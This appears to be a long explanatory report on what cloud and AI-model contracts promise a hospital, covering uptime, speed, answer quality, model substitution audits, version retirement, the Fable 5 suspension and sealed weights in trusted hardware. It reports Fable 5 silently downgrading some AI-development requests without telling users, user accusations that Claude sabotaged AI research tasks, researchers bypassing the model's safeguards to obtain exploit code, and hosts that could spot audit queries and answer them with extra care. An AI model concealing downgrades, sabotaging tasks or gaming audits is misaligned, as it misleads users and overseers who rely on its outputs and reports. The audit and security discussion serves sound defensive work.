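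All three agreements make service credits the customer's only remedy for poor availability, although AWS allows the customer's main agreement to override this. Microsoft specifically rules out compensation for lost revenue and operating costs. Credits normally reduce future bills, so a customer that leaves after a bad month may never benefit.

### Speed and reserved capacity

A service can be available but too slow to use. Three measurements describe its speed and capacity. Tokens per minute is the amount of text a customer may process each minute, counting both what it sends and what it receives. Time to first token is how long the user waits before an answer begins. The hosts here define tokens per second as how quickly the rest of the answer arrives.

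Customers can buy a fixed number of tokens per minute in advance. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* prices a unit of 50,000 tokens per minute for GPT-5.4 at $300 a day, with a minimum of 30 days, so the smallest purchase costs $9,000. Each output token counts as six input tokens. A discharge summary that needs 6,000 tokens of patient records and produces 500 tokens of text would use 9,000 tokens, so one unit is enough for about five summaries a minute.

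Google's speed guarantee applies only to customers with reserved capacity. The target for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 60 tokens per second. Google measures the median (p50) speed of a customer's eligible requests in each five-minute interval, and the interval fails if the median is below the target. Google owes the customer a credit if fewer than 99% of the month's intervals pass.

A median speed target covers only half of the requests. Suppose the hospital sends 100 requests in five minutes, and Google answers 51 at 80 tokens per second and 49 at 5 tokens per second. A 600-token summary then takes 7.5 seconds for some doctors and two minutes for others, but the interval still meets the target because the median is 80. Google could answer those 49 requests even more slowly without missing the target.

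Microsoft uses the average speed in each minute. In the example, the average would be about 43 tokens per second, which would miss a target of 60. But very fast answers can hide slow ones in an average. If 49 requests ran at 130 tokens per second and 51 at 5, the average would be 66 and would meet the target, although most answers were slow. The median would be 5 and would miss it.

Both hosts allow 1% of the intervals to fail, which is 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. Both also measure speed only after the first token. Google starts at the first token that is not part of the model's "thinking", the working that some models produce before answering, so a model could think for a minute, then write at 100 tokens per second and meet the target. Google's guarantee also covers only answers of more than 75 tokens, sent piece by piece through one global endpoint, in response to inputs of no more than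 200,000 tokens.

A promise about slower requests would be more useful to the hospital. The hospital could ask the host to begin 95% of answers within two seconds and finish 95% within 30 seconds. The two sides would have to agree on a maximum size for requests and answers, because the time depends on how much the customer asks the model to read and write.

Bedrock's SLA has no speed target. A model that takes ten minutes to write each summary still counts as 100% available if it returns no errors.

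### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise directly

Buying from the developer does not necessarily bring a stronger guarantee. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime SLA for each model in Fast mode, a tier that costs more than standard access. It also guarantees GPT-5.6 Sol a speed of more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time. The GPT-6 models have only the uptime guarantee.

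Coverage also depends on the customer's contract. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, "eligible Enterprise agreements" may provide credits when OpenAI misses its speed targets. When Fast mode was still called Priority processing, an OpenAI employee wrote in the developer forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA* that the speed SLA was typically limited to larger customers who worked with the sales team. Customers in the thread had asked how to measure the speed they were getting, and the employee said that a dashboard was coming.

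Ordinary customers have less protection. On a help page titled *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?*, OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it "will be publishing SLAs" and was working hard to do so. A small hospital that wants OpenAI's models with a published schedule of service credits could buy them from Microsoft instead.

Anthropic offers "best-effort availability" on the standard tier of its API, according to its *Service tiers*. Its Priority Tier targets 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and existing buyers cannot use it with Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or the other newest models. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. Other customers get a stronger published promise on Bedrock, though the Bedrock SLA does not cover the Claude Platform on AWS.

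Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API had about 99.05% uptime over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, according to Anthropic's own status data. The institute, which advises data-centre operators, calls this substandard for business services.

Claude had two further disruptions on 13 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. The first mainly blocked logins to the chatbot and the coding tool. The second also affected the API and lasted from 13:09 to 15:38 UTC. If every API request had failed during those 149 minutes, uptime for the month would have been 99.66%, which would have met Anthropic's old target of 99.5% but not a promise of 99.9%. Anthropic described the problem as degraded performance, so many requests probably succeeded.

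The newest models tend to have the weakest guarantees, probably because a company cannot safely promise a speed until it has run a model under heavy use for some time. OpenAI makes no speed promise for GPT-6, and Google's covers only Gemini 2.5. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that customers could reserve capacity for Gemini 4 Neon by November. A hospital that needs predictable service may have to choose an older model.

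### Who promises what in each setting

Published weights come "as is", so a hospital that uses them on its own server has to keep the server working. A server that is available 99% of the time is down for about seven hours a month. With a second such server that fails independently, both would be down 0.01% of the time, or about four minutes a month. But two servers in one basement share a power supply and a network, so they can fail together, and both are down for longer than that.

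The hospital can rent the machines instead and get an SLA on those. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promises 99.5% uptime for custom models deployed on at least two nodes, or machines. Using one node costs less but comes with no guarantee. Google also excludes errors caused by the customer's software, so it owes nothing for crashes in the program that the hospital chose to run the weights.

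When a system runs on the customer's own site, the provider and the customer have to divide the work. In an AWS AI Factory, the customer's responsibilities include space, power and network connectivity, according to Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers' existing infrastructure* (2025). Amazon's descriptions do not mention cooling, but the owner of a data centre normally provides it, and AI chips will shut down without it.

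AWS states in its FAQ that the same SLAs apply to services in an AI Factory as in its own data centres. AWS assesses the site first, and only its own staff may operate the equipment. If the equipment fails, AWS owes a credit on the usual terms. If the hospital's power fails, AWS can rely on its exclusions for causes outside its control and for the customer's equipment. Microsoft's agreement is more explicit and excludes failures of networks or devices "at your site".

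The customer's actual uptime is then lower than the SLA figure. If AWS's equipment and the hospital's power each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working 99.8% of the time. The other 0.2% is about 86 minutes a month, and only the half caused by AWS's equipment could count towards a credit.

It is also unclear how AWS would measure uptime for a single AI Factory. The Bedrock SLA dates from October 2023, two years before AWS announced AI Factories, and it calculates uptime for each account and region. AWS attaches each factory to a "parent" region. If a bank uses Bedrock in both its factory and the parent region, successful requests in the region could raise its measured uptime even when requests in the factory fail. A customer paying for a factory is large enough to negotiate and should ask for a separate measurement.

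| Setting | Who promises uptime | What the customer must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer, if the customer's contract includes an SLA | Its own software and internet connection |
| Third-party cloud | Host | Its own software and connection, within its quota |
| Cloud company's equipment in the customer's building | Host, for its equipment and services | Space, power, network and normally cooling |
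| Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware | Usually nobody, though suppliers may sell support | The machines and the building, plus the checks that release the key |
| Weights handed over in full | Nobody, unless the customer hires a host | Everything, or only its own software if it hires a host |

The hospital can rely less on any one host's guarantee by arranging a fallback. It could send requests to a second host when the first fails, or keep a smaller open-weight model on its own server. The fallback has to avoid whatever brought down the main service. If the hospital reaches two cloud services through the same internet connection, it will lose access to both when that connection fails, and neither host will owe it a credit.

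## Promises about answer quality, model versions and withdrawal

Standard SLAs do not promise correct answers. Under AWS's, Google's and Microsoft's uptime formulas, a discharge summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy counts as a success if it arrives without an error code. Hosts have good reasons not to guarantee correctness. A model normally chooses each word at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a good summary one time and a poor one the next. Correctness also depends on the task, since a summary that suits a family doctor may leave out something a surgeon needs. The customer also writes the prompt, so the host isn't at fault if the hospital's software attaches the wrong patient's blood tests.

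### A contract for quality

For these reasons, a host won't promise that every answer will be right, but it could still promise that a certain share will be. Manufacturers have long sold goods on similar terms. The buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and rejects the batch if too many items fail.

For a language model, the contract would need a test set, a pass mark and a sampling rule. The hospital and the host could agree on several thousand old patient records with the names removed, a fixed prompt and fixed model settings. A summary of a record would fail if it left out an allergy, a current drug or the main diagnosis. Each quarter the hospital would draw records at random from the set, and doctors would grade the new summaries without knowing when the model wrote them. The host would owe a credit if the pass rate fell significantly below 92%. These terms define a correct answer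 and fix the prompt in advance, and random variation largely averages out across the sample.

The averaging takes a lot of answers, though. Suppose the hospital compares each quarter with the last one and wants to notice a fall from 92% to 90%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed (its significance level) and should catch a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time (its power). These two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of graded answers needed in each quarter is

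n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

If a doctor takes five minutes to grade a summary, grading 3,200 summaries takes 267 hours and costs $32,000 at $120 an hour. For the hospital group that pays its host $100,000 a month, that equals more than a tenth of its quarterly bill. A credit of 10% of one month's bill would be $10,000, less than a third of the grading cost.

If the hospital measures each quarter against the fixed 92% mark instead of the previous sample, it needs only about 1,500 answers a quarter, because only one of the two figures is subject to chance. If it only wants to notice a fall of five points between quarters, it needs about 590 in each. With 200 a quarter, the pass rate would have to drop to about 83% before the hospital had an 80% chance of noticing. If doctors get one verdict in 20 wrong at random, it needs about 5,500 answers instead of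 3,200.

False alarms would also cost the host money. Half of the 5% false alarms would look like a decline in quality, so a host with 1,000 customers, each testing once a quarter, would owe credits to about 25 of them every quarter even if the service had not changed. The host would have to include the cost of these credits in its price.

A dishonest host could recognise the test records and answer them with extra care. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how hosts might cheat on the model they sell, covers hosts that detect benchmark questions. The hospital can make the test records harder to recognise by mixing them into its ordinary traffic. It could also grade a random sample of live summaries, which measures the quality patients get. But that pass rate might fall in a winter when patients are sicker and their records are longer, and a host could reasonably refuse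 to pay for that.

A host can guarantee quality if the task is narrow enough to grade and the customer is large enough to pay for the grading. Most customers are too small, so they depend on the host to notice when its answers get worse.

### When the service stays up and the answers get worse

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such declines. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs from August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes made in spring 2026 to the company's coding tool and two related products.

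| Cause | Dates | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | Worse answers | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
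| Bug in the software that picks each word | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of the choice | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default setting for reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Faster but weaker answers | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetful and repetitive answers | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
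| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one evaluation | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A small average share of affected requests can hide large effects on individual customers. In August 2025, after one request went to a wrong server, the customer's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The same model also behaved differently depending on the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud, and the other two bugs affected neither platform.

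A quarterly test might have missed the first bug. Even if all the misrouted answers, 0.8% of the total, had failed, the pass rate would have fallen only from 92% to about 91.3%, and the hospital would have needed more than 20,000 graded answers in each period to detect the drop.

Anthropic had far more data than any customer but was still slow to detect the decline in quality. Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also blamed its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. In 2026, several weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction to write briefly, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the drop in quality.

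User complaints alone are weak evidence that a model has got worse. Willison (2025) wrote that they are often unfounded, and found the August case notable because Anthropic confirmed that Opus 4.1 had performed worse for 56.5 hours. In late November 2026, users accused Claude models of sabotaging AI research tasks. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic denied degrading such answers when serving requests, apart from a mistake in Fable 5's first two days. Some of the users had asked the model to explain itself. Drew Breunig, a software founder, said this proves nothing because the model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

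None of these faults would have earned an uptime credit. Anthropic did log the 2025 problems on its public status page, as *Model output quality* (2025) records, so a host can track quality faults separately from outages. In April 2026 it also voluntarily reset all subscribers' usage limits. Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected, so a hospital that sends prompts through the API had nothing to claim for.

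### Checking which model the host runs

A host could more easily promise that it will always run the model it advertises, because it controls this completely and the promise does not depend on the customer's prompts. But customers cannot see which model the host is running, and a host that charges for one model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls this model substitution and counts quantisation as a form of it. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

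Early detection methods struggled with hosts that mix the genuine model with another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a statistical test for hosts of open-weight models, and warned that a dishonest host could spot unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (October 2026), from researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presented a detection method that needs only 200 ordinary requests and the returned text.

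The auditor runs each returned answer through its own copy of the advertised model and scores how unlikely the model was to write it. Honest hosts use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more varied. These settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch and corrects for it. Answers from a substitute model tend to still score high after this correction. The auditor counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above what the advertised model would normally produce, and accuses the host if there are more than an honest host would plausibly return under any of 16 to 19 common configurations.

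The researchers tried the method on 26 apparently honest services that hosted two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It wrongly flagged the worst-affected service in 6.9% of simulated audits and the others less often. The researchers also imitated dishonest hosts by mixing in real answers from other models. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Two earlier methods, including the rank-based one, detected no substitutions under the same conditions. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

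The detection method did worst when the substitute was closely related to the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform and writing longer answers, the method detected nothing at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. A customer would probably mind this substitution less than a switch to a much weaker model, but would still not be getting what they paid for. The dishonest hosts were set up for the study, so the results do not show how often real hosts cheat.

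A contract would have to allow for false accusations. If each monthly audit were independent and had a 6.9% chance of a false alarm, an honest host would be more likely than not to fail at least one in a year. A failed audit is a good reason to repeat the test or ask for logs, but not to end the contract. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as the same model. The researchers treated weights stored with 8 bits per number as honest and set aside services that used 4 bits, and a contract could specify the precision.

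The method does not work for closed models, because the auditor needs a copy of the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking closed models through the reasoning summaries that hosts show to customers. Without such a check, a hospital that uses Claude or GPT can only repeat its own graded test and ask the host about any change.

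### Version numbers and stand-in models

Developers give each release a fixed name so that customers can avoid unexpected changes. OpenAI, for example, sold a dated version of one model as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 alongside the plain name gpt-4o, which it could redirect to a newer version. Requesting the dated version is called pinning. According to Willison, Anthropic has emphasised that it does not change a model's weights after release without changing the version number.

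Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the rest of the service. All the faults in the table arose in routing, software, settings or instructions, while the weights stayed the same. Safety filters can change too, and the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much this matters.

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer queries on some sensitive topics in place of Fable 5. It expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Anthropic also disclosed in its 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would downgrade some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. After researchers complained, the company apologised within days and promised to make every such fallback visible, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. It kept the restriction, citing national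 security and its ban on building competing models.

To the customer, the hidden version was silent substitution, because the user asked for one model and got a weaker one. Anthropic had a reason other than cost and had disclosed the practice, but in a long document of a kind few customers read. The visible version is much less troubling, because a hospital that knows which model wrote a summary can check it more carefully or try another supplier.

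The API normally returns no answer to a declined request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the response carries code 200, the standard code for success, with a note of the refusal and the filter responsible. An uptime formula that counts only server errors would therefore count a refusal as a success. The customer can ask in advance for another Claude model to answer instead, but only from a set list. For Fable 5.1, the list is Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

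Automatic fallback to another model works only on Anthropic's own API. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds ignore the setting, so customers there have to program the retry themselves. The institute's software records which model wrote each answer. A hospital's software should do the same, or its quarterly test may mix answers from two models without anyone noticing.

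### Retirement

A pinned version lasts only until the developer retires it. The 92 days' notice that Thoughtworks described is short for a customer that has to meet a quality standard. Four doctors who each spend five hours a week on grading would need about 93 days to grade 3,200 summaries from the replacement model, and they would still have to fix any problems they found.

A hospital can save time by grading the old and new models on the same records. If the new model does worse on 5% of the summaries and better on 3%, the hospital can detect the two-point fall with about 1,600 records. It has to keep the old model's answers, because it can't produce them again after the retirement date. A contract could oblige the host to give six months' notice and to run both versions for the last three of those months.

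### The Fable 5 suspension

Notice periods do not help when a government orders a withdrawal. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of a directive that came three days after the model's release. A US official told Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it first failed at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

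The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had good reason to play down the risk in its account, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them.

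Standard SLAs probably did not cover the gap. Most direct customers probably had no uptime promise, because Anthropic's standard tier is best-effort. Willison's script received code 404, which means "not found" and does not count as a failure under AWS's SLA. AWS and Microsoft could also have treated a government order as a cause outside their control. Anthropic did not mention credits in either of its statements on the suspension.

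Even an SLA without these exclusions would have paid the hospital little. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 of June's 30 days. If the hospital's AWS account had used only that model, its uptime for the month would have been about 40%, and AWS would have credited the whole bill. But the hospital pays per request and could send requests on only four days, so the credit would have refunded those four days' charges without compensating it for the 18 days the model was unavailable. A customer that pays in advance for a month of capacity has more to lose. Its contract needs a clause that refunds unused time and, where the law does not already give one, a right to leave early.

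The error message advised users to switch to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital that had already run its acceptance test on Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening, but any other hospital would have had to use summaries from a model it hadn't tested or go without them.

Fable 5 came back under the same name but behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and it acknowledged that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A hospital's patient summaries would probably not have triggered the filter, but the hospital's programmers might have noticed the difference.

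### Weights that never change

A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own server does not face retirement dates or new filters, and it can compare an old model with a new one for as long as it likes.

The answers can still change, because they also depend on the software and the chips. In Anthropic's third bug of 2025, the program that selected each word sometimes gave completely wrong results, only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next. A hospital should therefore rerun its acceptance test whenever it updates its inference software. Never updating avoids this risk but leaves known security holes open.

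A model with fixed weights also keeps its faults. If it misreads an abbreviation for a drug dose, it will keep doing so until the hospital changes the prompt, fine-tunes the model or replaces it. The model has no information about medicines approved after its training, so the hospital has to supply a current list with each request. The developer may publish a better version, but a licence such as MIT does not oblige it to. Anthropic found and fixed its 2025 bugs within about six weeks of the first one, helped by complaints from a very large number of users, whereas the hospital would have only its own doctors to report problems.

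## Keeping closed weights secret on a customer's hardware

A hospital that downloads open weights can keep its model for as long as it likes. Developers of closed models will not hand over readable files, but some now let their models run in the customer's own building without giving the customer a usable copy of the weights. NVIDIA's reference architecture is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's data, whereas a cloud API protects only the weights and open weights protect only the data.

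### Why encrypting the files is not enough

If the developer encrypts the weights before delivery, someone who steals the disk cannot read them. But the weights have to be readable while the model runs, so an administrator of an ordinary server can copy them, or the decryption key, from memory. A model with 400 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 400 gigabytes, which a network link of 10 gigabits per second could send off-site in under six minutes.

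A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep the administrator out. *Confidential Computing Primer*, which the model developer Cohere wrote for its customers, explains that the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that it generates internally and never reveals to software. The operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one server into several virtual machines) can therefore read only encrypted data. The processor destroys the key when the TEE shuts down.

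Protecting only the main processor (CPU) would leave the weights exposed, because the graphics processor (GPU) holds them while it does the heavy computation. The policy blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, dates the first GPU with this kind of protection, NVIDIA's H100, to July 2023. Around the start of 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs seemed to be the only AI chips that offered it. Public documents showed no equivalent memory encryption on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs.

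A developer can instead attach an unprotected AI chip to a TEE on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this method but warn that it "is not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the AI chip.

### A sealed launch, step by step

Suppose a developer agrees to supply a closed model for the hospital to run on its own servers. The launch works similarly in NVIDIA's design, the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and a newer standard called the Weight Custody Manifest.

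1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays on its own key server. The hospital receives the encrypted weights, the encrypted data key and a loader program.
2. The hospital's server starts the loader inside a TEE. The loader asks the key server for a challenge, which is a random number that works only once. Without a challenge, somebody could record the evidence from an honest launch and replay it later from an unprotected machine.
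3. The CPU signs a report containing the challenge, a measurement of the software in the TEE, and a public key that the loader has just created. The measurement is a short number calculated from the software, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. A verifier checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that the makers have not revoked the chips' certificates, and that the challenge is fresh. It compares the measurements with a list that the developer has approved. In NVIDIA's design, the verifier can pass the GPU's report to a checking service that NVIDIA runs.
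5. If everything matches, the key server decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the loader's public key. If anything differs, the hospital gets no key.
6. The loader opens the data key with the matching private key, which exists only inside the TEE. It decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
7. The hospital sends its prompts to the model and receives the answers. The developer sees neither.

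All the messages pass through the hospital's own software, which can block them but cannot read the keys.

The loader cannot contain any of the developer's secrets, because the hospital's staff could take it apart and find them. Both sides gain from reading its source code, since the developer can check that it doesn't leak the weights and the hospital can check that it doesn't leak patient records. But whoever compiles the code could add something that isn't in the source. To guard against this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that it gets an identical file.

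Attestation can also protect customers. Cohere sells a hosted service in which the customer's software checks the TEE before sending a prompt, and does not connect if the TEE is running unexpected code.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest as an open standard in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs conditions for access, and a key broker releases the key to the weights only to a machine that meets them. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

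The release includes a public suite of 91 tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. Passing them all shows that the code follows the standard's rules. The tests use made-up certificates instead of the chip makers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload together in one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. A developer whose copy passes all 91 tests therefore still needs a separate test, on the machines the hospital will use, to find out whether the hospital's chips keep anything secret.

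OPAQUE also tried the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence, though the company was testing its own product, and nobody with access to those machines was trying to steal the key. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of its toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That supports the claim that the published files match the source code, but the source code could still contain mistakes.

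### Claude in an AWS AI Factory

ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* stresses that customers who use Claude in an AI Factory do not download the model, because AWS operates the machines in their building. The OpenAI models available there vary by location. Claude Fable is available only in a limited number of regions, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*.

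The hospital's administrators have no login to these machines, and the hospital's software reaches Claude through the same interface as in the ordinary cloud. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on AWS to keep the weights from the customer, whereas the developer in the NVIDIA design relies on attestation and its own key server.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic" and that Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. Nitro is the hardware and firmware that AWS uses to isolate one customer's work from another's and from its own staff. AWS's product page goes further and describes restrictions that keep out everyone, "including AWS". Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was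 one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. ENTER.CO notes that the security statements come from the companies themselves.

An AI Factory stays connected to the rest of AWS, because customers manage it through the console of its parent region. Gigazine's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026) describes a system diagram published by Anthropic in which Claude's computation, the automated safety checks on prompts and any retained data stay in the customer's building, while system management and software updates go through the parent region.

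According to AWS's FAQ, which predates the Claude launch, the work stays inside the factory unless the customer connects it to services in the region, such as the storage service S3. A hospital that saves its summaries to an ordinary S3 folder has moved patient data off its premises, even though Claude wrote the summaries on site.

Firmware updates also limit the "Zero Operator Access" guarantee. AWS writes the Nitro firmware and can install a new version while the machines are running. Even if its staff have no way to log in under the present version, the customer has to trust AWS not to ship one that lets them in. Attestation could reveal such a change if somebody outside AWS checks the measurements and knows what they should be.

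Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review in which the security consultancy NCC Group examined AWS's claims about Nitro. They also note that AWS includes the no-access promise in its service terms. The review predates AI Factories by two years and Nitro v7 by more, so it cannot confirm Amazon's current claims about AI chips. There is also little operating experience to draw on. Amazon described its three named customers as looking to bring Claude on site, and one of them, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, said only that it was exploring the idea.

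| | Sealed weights on the hospital's servers | Claude in an AI Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Hospital | AWS |
| Who can physically reach them | Hospital staff and anyone they let in | AWS staff, and anyone the hospital lets into the room |
| What keeps the weights from the hospital | TEE, attestation and the developer's key server | Lack of any login, plus AWS's isolation hardware |
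| What crosses the hospital's network boundary | Attestation evidence, keys and new releases | Management traffic, software updates and whatever the hospital sends to the region |
| Outside evidence | Published research on particular chips | 2023 review of an earlier Nitro system |

### Four assumptions behind the secrecy claim

The weights in a sealed launch stay secret only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail independently: the chips' signing keys are safe, the software in the TEE leaks nothing, the key server releases keys correctly, and nobody extracts the weights from the hardware itself.

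Attestation depends on a signing key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a report that identifies an ordinary computer as a sealed TEE. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature does not show whether the key was authorised or stolen, so the broker would release the weights' key as usual. If the broker accepts any genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker could extract the signing key from a chip they bought, without touching the hospital's server. The developer can prevent this by registering the hospital's chips and rejecting all others. Chip makers can also revoke a stolen key, but only after they learn of the theft.

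The software assumption is easy to overrate because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is secure. If the approved loader has a bug, the hospital running it will still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic worry about flaws in how the loader reads prompts or key-server messages, since an attacker could use such a flaw to run code inside the TEE. An attacker could also watch the program at work if the TEE were running in debug mode, which developers use for testing.

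After the developer fixes the bug, the old loader is still on the hospital's disk. An attacker could start the faulty version again and ask for the key, so the developer has to remove its measurement from the approved list. After that, any customer that has not updated cannot restart its model. If the hospital has not updated and loses power the next day, its doctors get no summaries until its technicians install the new loader.

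Even if the loader keeps the weights perfectly secret, the customer still receives the model's outputs, and someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model.

Whether the key-release assumption holds depends largely on where the developer puts its key server. A cloud company's key-management service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the access rules to give themselves permission to decrypt, and the cloud company could also bypass the rules. A key server on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer then has to write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. They advise logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the server offline until someone needs it.

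A leaked key does more damage if the developer has used it for many customers, so each customer should have its own. Changing the key later does not protect copies encrypted with the old one. Somebody who copied the encrypted weights in 2026 can keep them for years and decrypt them if the old key ever leaks.

The assumption about physical extraction is the weakest on a customer's premises, because the developer cannot guard the room. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND called for the most sensitive models to be protected by TEEs that resist physical attack. According to elsiejang1, RAND found that GPUs did not yet meet this requirement and cited NVIDIA's own documents on the H100. The H100 protects its memory by controlling access to it rather than encrypting it. The newer Blackwell generation adds encryption of the traffic between GPUs, which matters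 for large models because they run on many GPUs at once.

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone who can attach equipment to a server's memory can recover secrets from recent Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys behind attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their processors' security features are not designed to stop such physical attacks. OPAQUE refers customers to the published research and does not claim to have solved the problem. Cohere lists physical attacks among the remaining risks, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect clues such as timing. NVIDIA does not include physical attacks in its list of what its container design leaves unprotected.

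These attacks take skill, equipment and time alone with the machine, which most hospital employees do not have. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims for enough protection to make an attack "not an economically or logically viable" option. But model weights are worth more than most data, and a thief who would not work for a month to steal a set of discharge letters might do so to steal a leading AI model.

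A single successful theft is also enough to expose the weights, so the risk grows with the number of sites. Nobody knows the true figure, but suppose that each site has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights in this way, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 10% with 10 sites and 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with 100 sites. A developer that believes these numbers has good reason to restrict its strongest models to a few sites.

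### The cloud company as a possible thief

The sealed launch is designed to protect the weights from whoever runs the machines. That could include a cloud company, and developers already depend on several. By late 2025, for example, Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A senior manager at a cloud company who wanted a copy of a model would have advantages that no hospital has. The company's staff have legitimate reasons to be near the servers. The company may host the key server and may have designed the isolation hardware. Even where staff cannot log in to a machine, they may be able to copy or reconfigure it through the cloud's administration tools. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a rival's weights would be useful to them.

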